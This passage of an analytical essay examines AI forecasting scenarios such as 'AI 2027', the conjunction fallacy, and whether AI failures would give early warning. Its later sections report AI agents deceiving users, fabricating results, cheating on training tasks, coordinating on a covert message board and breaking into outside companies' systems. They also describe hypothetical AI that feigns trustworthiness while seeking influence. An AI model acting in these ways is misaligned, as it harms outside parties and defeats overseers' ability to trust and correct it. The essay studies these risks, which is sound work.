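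Much depends on what the process can detect. Everyone on board notices an open window, but a flaw that appears only after a rare change in tax law could pass every test, and for that flaw k might be close to 1. Clients also notice price and speed long before bad drafting, so competition will favour cheap, fast contract reviews much more strongly than sound ones. The aeroplane example is therefore an objection to counting designs, but only weak evidence that AI will be safe. Another objection to counting is that there is no agreed way to list all possible AI systems, so f could be almost anything.

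Reasoning from the process can also go wrong, as it did when Drexler expected many narrow systems and missed the savings from adapting one general model. But his mistake was a specific claim about costs, and within a few years people could see that it was wrong. That is an advantage over an image of a robot office, which is hard to check until such an office exists. Adding detail to the image wouldn't help, since detail can make a story more convincing without making it more likely.

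Vagueness is a poor argument for either alarm or calm. Some people relax because nobody can describe the danger concretely, while others worry because nobody can describe a safe outcome. Both groups treat not knowing what AI will look like as evidence about what it will do. A vague picture is a reason to take more outcomes seriously, so someone who was 99% sure that an AI economy would turn out well, or that it would end in disaster, should become less sure.

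## What written scenarios can show

Some researchers have tried to make the picture less vague by writing scenarios, which are detailed stories about one way AI could develop. People use them for three purposes:

- To show that an abstract claim has at least one coherent instance. If someone expects AI to do most of the economy's work while people stay in charge, a story can describe a world in which both are true.
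- To expose hidden assumptions. Describing what happens each year forces a writer to decide things that a phrase like "AI automates science" leaves open.
- To forecast. A story with dates and numbers can turn out to be right or wrong.

An unlikely story can still serve as an example. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write down world GDP for every year until AI began improving explosively. He couldn't write even one plausible version unless the change was ridiculously fast. A single consistent story would have met his request even if it had a one in a million chance of coming true, though it would be worthless as a forecast.

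### Drafts and critics

In 2021 the research group AI Impacts began collecting stories about possible futures with AI for its *AI Vignettes Project*. The main aim was to check whether abstract views about AI, especially predictions of human extinction and proposals for avoiding it, had plausible concrete examples. The organisers also hoped to improve people's intuitions, notice recurring themes and cover enough different futures to reduce bias. Participants wrote a draft and asked others whether it was realistic, then kept revising it and asking again until they received little criticism.

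Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, gave examples of the criticism he wanted, such as asking whether the US government would really do nothing at that point in a story, or why and how twenty nations had promised not to build AI agents. Writers didn't need literary talent or even realistic views, because the aim was to write something down and then improve it.

In one version of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, an AI company discovers that its best system is working against it and locks the memory that its copies share. A reader, Wei Dai, asked why such a capable system would let this happen. Kokotajlo, the lead author, replied that it might be very good at AI research but not at corporate politics. So the plot may depend on the AI having very uneven abilities, which the label "superhuman AI researcher" doesn't convey.

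Steve Newman questioned the speed of the story, in which AI does about a century of research in roughly one year. He expected at least one part of the research process to be too slow for this. The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that if AI were better than the best researchers at everything, no research task would still move at human speed. But he agreed that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious bottleneck. The exchange narrowed a vague disagreement about speed to one about how much AI could learn from a fixed number of chips.

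This process has an obvious weakness, since critics who share the writer's assumptions may run out of objections long before the story is realistic.

### Futures drawn at random

Writers also tend to choose events that suit the ending they have in mind. In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, Kokotajlo (2020) tried a different method, working with Asya Bergal to build a button that generates random futures. The user gives a probability to each item on a list of things that could happen before advanced AI arrives, such as a global catastrophe or a collapse in energy prices, and the button uses these probabilities to draw a future.

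People can easily believe that each of many surprises is fairly likely without noticing how strange a world they are predicting. Suppose someone lists 60 possible surprises and gives each a 20% chance. A typical future will contain about 12 of them, which may look far too eventful. Kokotajlo once got such crazy results that he concluded his probabilities were too high.

The button draws each event independently, even when events are connected. For example, the list includes both rapid progress in computer chips and stagnation. If a user gives each a 40% chance, 16% of the futures will contain both. Kokotajlo's partial solution was to draw five years at a time and update the probabilities after each draw. *What 2026 looks like* uses a similar method without the button. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, and then wrote a history of 2023.

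### Threshold 2030

The Threshold 2030 conference gave experts the AI and asked them to work out the economy. In October 2024, the research organisation Convergence Analysis and the forecasting site Metaculus brought 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters to Boston for two days. They considered three levels of AI ability in 2030:

| Level | What AI can do | What it still needs from people |
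|---|---|---|
| Improved current systems | More than the language models of 2024, with similar limitations | Instructions, because it doesn't act on its own |
| Powerful but narrow | Beats people at 95% of well-defined tasks | Oversight, and help with combining tasks and dealing with people |
| Powerful and general | Beats people at all mental work | Very little, since it can replace a worker in nearly any job |

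Participants wrote over 100 pages about these worlds. Their predictions ranged from modest unemployment and lower pay in creative industries at the lowest level of AI capability to 40% unemployment and a government basic income at the highest. They expected poor infrastructure and slow institutions to limit the spread of even the most capable AI. Five groups then drew cause-and-effect diagrams linking factors such as drug regulation and the length of clinical trials to productivity. Participants also wrote more than 80 questions for forecasters.

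Their own forecasts for 2030 were much less dramatic than the stories. They expected 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians, a 2% rise in global unemployment and little change in workers' share of income. This doesn't contradict the stories, because the forecasts didn't assume any of the three levels. For example, someone who sees a 5% chance of 40% unemployment, and otherwise expects 5% unemployment, has an average forecast of 6.75%.

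The exercise was useful for finding out what experts think would follow from a given kind of AI. It couldn't show which kind to expect, because the organisers had already decided that the most capable AI would be able to fill existing jobs.

### The conjunction problem

Every claim added to a story makes the whole story less likely to come true. If n claims are independent and each has probability p, the chance that all of them are true is pⁿ. For twelve claims at 90% each, that chance is 0.9¹², or about 28%. Yet extra detail can make a story feel more likely, because it gives events a cause.

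The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

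Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The typical estimate for the longer story was more than three times as high.

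In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited the Linda problem when he argued that *AI 2027* relied more on narrative technique than on forecasting. The blogger Scott Alexander had rewritten *AI 2027* to make it more engaging. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) warns that fiction about AI has to entertain and tends to give AI a body, neither of which makes it a better guide to the future.

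Marcus also calculated that if the story depends on eight independent steps, each with a 5% chance, the chance of all eight happening is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. He concluded that the chance of the darker ending within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero".

The multiplication is correct, but the steps aren't independent. An AI that greatly speeds up AI research makes a better AI soon afterwards much more likely. The formula that allows for this is

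P(all n steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all earlier steps)

If the first step has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight happening is about 0.4%. That is roughly a hundred million times Marcus's figure, but still too low to expect the exact story. Marcus also argued that a late step would push back the whole timeline. If so, the multiplication gives the chance of the story happening on schedule, and the same ending could still come later or by a different route.

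The AI Futures Project's published replies to critics don't answer Marcus by name. The scenario describes its story as "one of many possible futures", and a later note explains that 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, while the authors' median dates were somewhat later. They explained the gap in a reply to another writer, who had imagined a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests all delaying AI. If each of these shocks had an independent 30% chance, the most likely combination would be no shocks, at 34%, but there would be a 66% chance of at least one. A story that includes only the most likely event at each step will therefore leave out every shock and probably move too fast.

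In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms calls the scenario unrealistically smooth for this reason. He compares it to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take because they imagine it going to plan. Surprises can also speed up AI progress, but Harms thinks the worst ones could slow it down by more.

A scenario's low joint probability matters much less if readers judge its claims separately. Someone who makes twelve independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, will usually get at least ten right, despite a 72% chance of getting at least one wrong.

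### How the 2021 scenario turned out

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* over a year before ChatGPT came out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* remarks that a reader who missed the date could mistake it for a slightly muddled history of the next four years. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through it with Kokotajlo. Separating the form of AI from its speed and economic effects gives a mixed result:

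| Subject | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Models write notes to themselves and work for longer before answering, often with several components checking one another | Largely right |
| Form | AI assistants do serious economic work in 2026 | Right |
| Form | Assistants learn to act by playing games such as Diplomacy | Wrong: developers mostly used mathematics, coding and web research |
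| Speed | AI plays Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025 | A program did so in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
| Speed | The US and China are fighting over chips by 2024 | It began in 2022 |
| Economic effect | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Too low: more than a billion do |
| Economic effect | AI hasn't yet sped up world GDP growth in 2026 | Roughly right |

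Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step was for existing technology, and had been somewhat lucky with the timing. He said he was wrong about games because most of them would be very expensive for a model to process and would bring in little extra revenue, and he wished he had done more rough calculations about the business. Like Drexler, he was wrong about the form AI would take, and a better estimate of costs might have prevented the mistake.

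The largest errors concerned society. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate territories, each with its own software. He now thinks he was probably wrong, although the influence of bots is hard to measure. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but they took much longer to build.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded 35 of the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024. The yearly counts add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell from seven right out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024. These numbers are rough, because the grader spent about an hour and relied mainly on intuition. The grader also had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society. That difference would be expected if costs and existing technology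 limit the form of AI more than they limit politics.

This scenario became well known because it turned out well. If twenty people write scenarios and each has an independent 5% chance of doing this well, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Kokotajlo answered critics by challenging them to produce something they had written in 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. This fairly compares his skill with theirs, but it doesn't show how far to trust his next scenario.

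### How "AI 2027" is doing

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that most of the scenario's descriptions of AI in 2025 were accurate. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants that could order food or manage a budget, but few people used them. Coding agents did better and increasingly worked like employees. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that some of the descriptions were easy because they were already true in April 2025.

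The scenario was less accurate about the industry. In it, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among the top US companies at zero to two months. Soon after publication, Harms had objected to the scenario's having a single leading company.

The numbers for 2025 were mixed:

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard coding test by mid-2025, starting from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
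| Leading company's revenue, as an annual rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

To combine such results, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast each measure was moving compared with the story. They put the overall pace at about 65%, so a year in the story takes about 18 months in reality. That figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, and counting all fifteen equally would have given an average of 75%. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their own figure to about 75% based on more data. They have a stake in the result, but they published each prediction with its outcome, so others can check their grades.

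Only part of the 2026 chapters can be checked so far. In early 2026, OpenBrain's main model resembles "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". By the end of the year, junior programmers struggle to find work, while people who can manage teams of AI do very well. This reasonably describes the form AI has taken, and young workers in the most exposed occupations have lost ground.

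Revenue has grown faster than in the story. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in all of 2026, while Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of that year.

The story's most important prediction is that AI will speed up AI research. In early 2026, AI speeds up OpenBrain's progress in algorithms by 50%. Since the story attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing power, overall progress would be about 25% faster. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this would put real progress five months ahead of the story. But METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. At 1.3 times, if AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, it would be making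 progress about 24% faster, close to the story's figure for early 2026.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved both later and earlier while the story stayed the same. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do all of a leading company's coding was 2029. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, reported that even Kokotajlo now doubted AGI would come this decade. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the coding date from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing faster progress than expected, and by November the group expected AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 after all. Marcus's announcement was premature, and the November update doesn't vindicate the story, because a change in forecasts isn't a test of it.

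### Comparing rival stories

Even a perfect record up to the end of 2026 would be weak evidence for the rest of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* bases its 2025 and 2026 chapters largely on existing trends, but from 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, which is much harder to predict. The authors thought that even if they were broadly right, events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

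A correct prediction helps to choose between two stories only if they made it with different confidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result in story A / chance of the result in story B)

Suppose someone considers a fast story and a slow one equally likely, and one AI company then earns $35 billion in 2026. If that revenue had an 80% chance under the fast story and a 60% chance under the slow one, it raises the probability of the fast story from 50% to only 57%. If it had a 10% chance under the slow story, the probability rises to 89%.

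Several stories whose writers disagree are therefore useful. The AI Futures Project offered prizes for alternative scenarios and took bets. Jan Kulveit risked $800 to win $100 by betting that, by April 2028, *AI 2027* would be less accurate than *What 2026 looks like*. The AI Futures Project needed only an 11% chance of winning to break even, but joked in its post that it was practically giving Kulveit the money. Lunt thought *AI 2027* was far too fast and published rival predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027* so that readers could compare the two later.

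Stating assumptions separately from the story also helps, because readers can change one without throwing out the rest. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030 state their assumptions this way, as numbers. If a story mentions only the final growth rate, readers have no assumptions to adjust. Measurements can also improve later forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, began using AI companies' revenue and the speed-up in coding to estimate when AI will automate programming.

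Most published grades concern abilities, money and dates, but writers could make the form of AI just as easy to check. They could state how many models will do half of all paid AI work in 2030, how long a typical agent will run before a person looks at its work, and whether the agent will be able to sign a contract. Writers who imagine specialised services should give very different answers from writers who imagine one giant AI firm, and by 2031 at least one set of answers would be wrong.

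## Whether dangers would show themselves early

Waiting until 2031 to find out which writers were right makes sense only if nothing disastrous happens first. One reason for hope is that AI is entering the economy gradually, so any dangers may appear in mild forms while people can still do something about them.

Garfinkel argued to Lempel and colleagues that if AI systems tend to have some basic flaw, such as deceiving their designers, fairly capable systems should show it in ways that do limited damage before anyone builds a system whose failures could be catastrophic. If advanced AI is used throughout the economy and in politics by that point, somebody should have noticed the flaw. Gradual change also gives researchers and governments time to prepare, although Garfinkel admitted that people saw climate change coming and still haven't done enough about it.

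Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley working on AI safety, made a similar argument in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts. Shah's very rough guess was a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those worried about the long-term future did nothing more to prevent it. Shah's main reason was that AI would probably develop gradually, so developers could correct it along the way.

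The argument needs three things to be true:

- Widely used systems come before any that could cause a catastrophe.
- The failures of these systems resemble the dangerous failures that would come later.
- People notice the failures and fix their causes.

How plausible these are depends on the form AI takes:

| Picture of AI | Wide use before danger? | Do early failures resemble later ones? | Can people notice and fix them? |
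|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain in a box" | No | There are hardly any to learn from | There is almost no time |
| General models that improve gradually | Yes, if developers release them | Often, but a capable model might hide its faults | Yes, since retraining one model corrects every copy |
| Specialised services | Yes | Only partly, since combining services can create new dangers | Fairly easily, because each service has a limited job |
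| Firms staffed by AI | Probably | Partly, since managers and workers may share a fault | With difficulty, because few people see the work |
| Ordinary technology | Yes, perhaps by decades | Usually | Yes, since slow adoption leaves time for audits and rules |

### Widely used AI before dangerous AI

Wide use helps because it exposes rare faults. If a fault has a chance p of appearing each time someone uses a system, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is

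1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 1% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in a million uses, while customers who together use the system three million times have a 95% chance.

Yudkowsky has long doubted that AI will transform the economy before it becomes powerful enough to take over. One reason is that industries are often held back by things other than technology. AI could design cheaper houses and promising drugs, but planning rules and clinical trials would still limit how many reached the public. A system that could seize power wouldn't need anyone's permission. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests that people may need a separate term for a world with very strong AI tools that don't make everybody rich.

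The title refers to a definition from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, under which AI takes off slowly if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That means growth of about 19% a year for four years before any year of 100% growth. Anyone who relies on this definition might expect to see a clear warning in the economy.

Kokotajlo argued in December 2020 that the alarm could come too late. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, was mainly concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could happen well before any visible takeover. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from new AI abilities, but not necessarily the same abilities or after the same delay:

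- date of faster growth = date AI gains the abilities that growth needs + time for firms to adopt it
- point of no return = date AI gains the abilities that a takeover needs + time for the AI to use them

Suppose AI can transform the economy by 2028 but firms need six years to adopt it, so growth speeds up in 2034. Suppose also that AI gains the abilities needed for a takeover in 2030 and uses them within two years. The point of no return then comes by 2032, at least two years before growth speeds up, even though AI was able to transform the economy before it was able to take over.

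Kokotajlo gave several reasons the economic delay might be longer. To speed up growth, AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces, and someone has to design new products and build factories. A system that costs $1 million a day is too expensive to answer customers' emails, but it could still be worth the money as the secret adviser to a political faction. It might not even need to win a struggle for power if the only people trying to stop it were a small group of safety researchers, because it could support the officials who already thought the researchers were paranoid.

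In a loose historical precedent, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. Yet world output was still roughly on its ancient trend, and growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on this analogy, and it isn't clear what would correspond to an AI system.

One reply is that AI could be useful in far more ways than it could take over the world, so some extra economic growth should come before a takeover. Kokotajlo answered that AI might have to automate something like 30% of human tasks before growth sped up noticeably, and that those tasks could include enough to make a takeover possible. This shows that growth could come too late to serve as a warning, which is all Kokotajlo claimed, but not that it probably will.

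These objections are much stronger against using GDP as an alarm than against the claim that wide use comes first. People can learn about AI's faults from using it even if it adds little to output. Kokotajlo accepted that the market value of leading AI companies would be a better measure than world GDP. Their revenue is already a much clearer signal. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, while AI's effect on US growth remained hard to detect.

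A more serious problem is that the most consequential use of AI may be research inside the companies that make it. National accounts generally value research that a company does for itself at cost. Suppose a company employs 3,000 researchers at $1 million each, a total of $3 billion, or about 0.01% of US GDP. If AI doubled their output at no extra cost, recorded GDP wouldn't change until the company sold something better as a result.

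Something like this seems to be happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AI has helped Anthropic progress about twice as fast as before. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check most of the case, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

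The public has a much less complete view. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen steady progress with one large jump. Even specialists were surprised. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

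Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's models may therefore have crossed a threshold designed to give warning without the company recognising it.

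The evidence is mixed on whether AI will be widely used before it becomes dangerous. More than a billion people used AI before it caused any catastrophe, unlike in the "brain in a box" story. But developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, and if AI research keeps speeding up, the public's experience could fall further behind those models.

### Small failures that resemble large ones

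Early failures are useful only if they reveal the faults that matter later. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how an AI could hide such faults. If its goals conflicted with its developers', it might work out that they would correct it or shut it down if they knew. It would then deliberately behave well while it was weak, even in a million offices, and turn against them once they could no longer stop it.

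A clean test record is weak evidence that a model is not deceptive. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is careless, a careless model has a 10% chance of getting through testing undetected, and a sound model always passes. A clean result then reduces the chance that the model is careless to about 2%. If the 20% chance is instead that the model is deceptive, and a deceptive model gets through 95% of the time, the same result reduces the chance of deception only to about 19%.

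Shah accepted that almost any story in which AI works against people and causes extinction involves deception, but he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an AI deceiving people in a less serious case first. If a system had withheld important information, its developers would presumably want to know why. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, asked whether they might mistake the deception for an ordinary error and build a bigger version. Shah had no particular argument that this couldn't happen, but it seemed strange to him.

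Shah's expectation makes most sense if the ability to deceive improves gradually. A system's first attempts should then be clumsy, just as children tell unconvincing lies before they tell good ones. But a model could learn a great deal about deception from human writing, and might not try to deceive anyone until it was likely to succeed.

By 2026 people had caught many clumsy attempts at deception. According to The Decoder, METR published a report in May that drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. These incidents support Shah's view, since deception has appeared in cases that fell far short of catastrophe, but they can't rule out better deception that nobody has caught.

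The most detailed evidence comes from cybersecurity tests. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

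Anthropic identified two faults. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the test with stronger signs, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly did the same things, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

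Milder versions of both faults had appeared before. Claude Fable 5, for example, had found excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. An earlier model had searched for users' login details without permission. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were more severe than anything it had reported, but not a new kind of failure. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to hide what they did.

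The claim that small failures resemble larger ones has gained support, at least for recklessness and self-serving reasoning, but the resemblance was much easier to see afterwards. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that any model would behave this badly, partly because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Someone who had read about the price-fixing could have guessed that worse was possible, but not that a model would spend hours attacking real companies.

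These incidents provide much less evidence about deliberate, patient deception. The models pursued their tasks openly, so investigators could reconstruct what happened. An AI waiting for a better opportunity wouldn't have left that kind of record.

### Noticing and fixing

Shah expected the most disagreement about whether developers would fix the causes of a failure. They might instead "hack around it", correcting the visible problem and releasing the system again. Shah was optimistic because a great deal of research on fairness followed once people noticed that AI systems could be unfair. Companies kept selling the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. That reasoning is sensible for a moderately unfair system, but it would be disastrous for one whose next failure couldn't be undone.

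The best evidence for the pessimists is how OpenAI handled the supposedly isolated agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this timeline:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, along with some forbidden internet access |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes a piece of shared infrastructure |
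| 5 July | The security team starts to respond, without understanding the significance of the message board |
| By 8 July | The team has closed a known weakness and rebuilt the system, tests have resumed, and the agents have set up a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |

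The July repair removed the agents' message board but not their tendency to build one. The repair failed within days, and the second episode was far worse than the first. One problem was that the people who saw the early signs weren't in charge of the response. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it, which fits Garfinkel's idea that in an economy full of AI, many people are in a position to notice its failures.

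When OpenAI looked for deeper causes, it found that cheating had become more common during some of the training. Many of the test's 898 tasks may also have been impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's response was much more serious than the July repair. It isolated the main model responsible, delayed some training, strengthened its security and monitoring, and sped up training intended to make its models behave better.

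Anthropic's first diagnosis was also incomplete. The company started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and announced the first three on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that everything was simulated. If operational failures had been the whole explanation, disconnecting the tests from the internet would have been enough. By September the company had concluded that the models were also at fault, and that it had trusted their accounts too readily.

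The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, because its first search had missed some of the records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs of the tests. If each run left one transcript, a random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 2% chance of including any of them. Companies can therefore hold evidence of a serious failure for months without knowing it.

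The changes that followed did more than fix the configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in some tests and training, new monitors that can stop a model in the middle of a task, and stricter rules for outside testers. Testers now have to check that a task can be solved and tell the model what it is not allowed to do, not only what it is unable to do.

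Anthropic also looked for causes in training. Models practise on huge numbers of tasks, many of them scored automatically, and some of these tasks can be passed by cheating. The company had already stopped changing its training tasks for about a month in the spring to repair them, and had flagged more than 10% as faulty. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and other faulty tasks went undetected.

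To test whether faulty tasks matter, researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. After this training, it would sometimes attack outside systems in simulations to get a better score. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic found that a model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. This is good evidence that repairing training tasks addresses a cause of the behaviour, though Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

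Commercial pressure is harder to fix. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it ran into a legitimate obstacle, and another version without those tasks. Employees found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so the company chose it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the final model averaged about 4.1, compared with 2.8 for a version trained on a wider range of such tasks. A partial remedy therefore existed before the model's release, but the evidence for it was weak and the company preferred the more usable model.

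Newer models do better. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the situation was fake. It's hard to know what they would do in a real situation, and models that can recognise a test may behave better during it. Even if the improvement is entirely real, the problem is far from fixed, because the newer models still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs.

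The claim that people notice failures and fix their causes has lost the most support. Its defenders can point out that both companies published embarrassing findings, eventually looked for causes, and agreed to outside investigations. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and Anthropic agreed to a longer investigation. But the companies did much of this only after their models had attacked real organisations. Actual damage can be a useful warning when it is limited, but there is no guarantee that it will be limited.

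Faster research also leaves less time to respond. Suppose that, at the old pace of progress, a mild failure would appear a year before its dangerous version. If progress is twice as fast, developers have six months, and if it is four times as fast, they have three months. Anthropic took about six weeks to go from its first disclosure to its September assessment, and METR's investigation was due to last at least another eight weeks. Developers then have to retrain a model and check whether the fix worked. Anthropic cites the need for more time as one reason to support a coordinated slowdown, since a company that slowed down alone would give its own researchers more time but would not affect a rival's models.

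## Failures in an economy of many AI systems

Retraining a model helps when the fault lies in that model, but in some accounts of how AI could go disastrously wrong, no single model is at fault. In these accounts, thousands of firms and governments use AI for ordinary work, and people lose control without any one system seizing power.

An argument about one rebellious agent depends mainly on the agent's goals and abilities, but an argument about a whole economy also depends on what share of tasks AI performs, how much autonomy it has, how far anyone who holds back would fall behind competitors, and whether people would lose too much by switching it off.

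### Getting what you measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes an AI catastrophe in two parts, both of which assume that researchers never find a reliable way to make AI try to do what people want. Christiano doubted that catastrophe would instead come from one malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise.

The first part starts from the fact that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. An AI that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. It can't use trial and error to learn how to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves the vote, because nobody can score the answer. Better AI would widen the gap between what can be achieved on these two kinds of goal. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. People would correct the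 measures for a while, but eventually the job would become too complicated for them and they would hand it to AI, which would again pursue something measurable. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but they really would be getting richer for a while, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

Whether people end up worse off depends on how the measure can go wrong. Suppose an AI drafts many replies to a tenant's question and sends the one with the highest score. The score is the sum of real help and flattery, which vary independently along bell curves of equal width. The best of 100 replies gives about 1.8 standard deviations more help than average, and the best of 10,000 gives about 2.7. The chosen reply also contains more flattery, but the tenant still gains from the larger search. Suppose instead that one reply in 5,000 is a lie that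 outscores every honest answer. The chance that the AI sends such a lie is 2% when it drafts 100 replies and 86% when it drafts 10,000.

History so far looks more like the first case. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, report Garfinkel's observation that since the industrial revolution people have pursued more measures, and pursued them harder, while life has kept improving. That record is less reassuring if AI finds clever lies that people would never have thought of.

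In the second part of Christiano's story, some AI systems come to seek influence. Training keeps behaviour that scores well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to score well, since people give more responsibility to useful systems. Christiano didn't know how often this would happen. Many goals would lead a system to seek influence, but training changes systems gradually and might produce roughly the right goals before any system was clever enough to fake them. Once influence-seeking systems existed, though, rewarding systems that seemed trustworthy would also reward those that were best at pretending to be.

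Influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful for years. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster would cause a few automated systems to fail. The disruption would push others into situations unlike any in their training, and they would fail too. Once people could no longer recover from such a breakdown, the influence-seeking systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate.

The links between systems matter a great deal here. If each failure causes R further failures on average, one initial failure leads to a total of

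1 / (1 − R)

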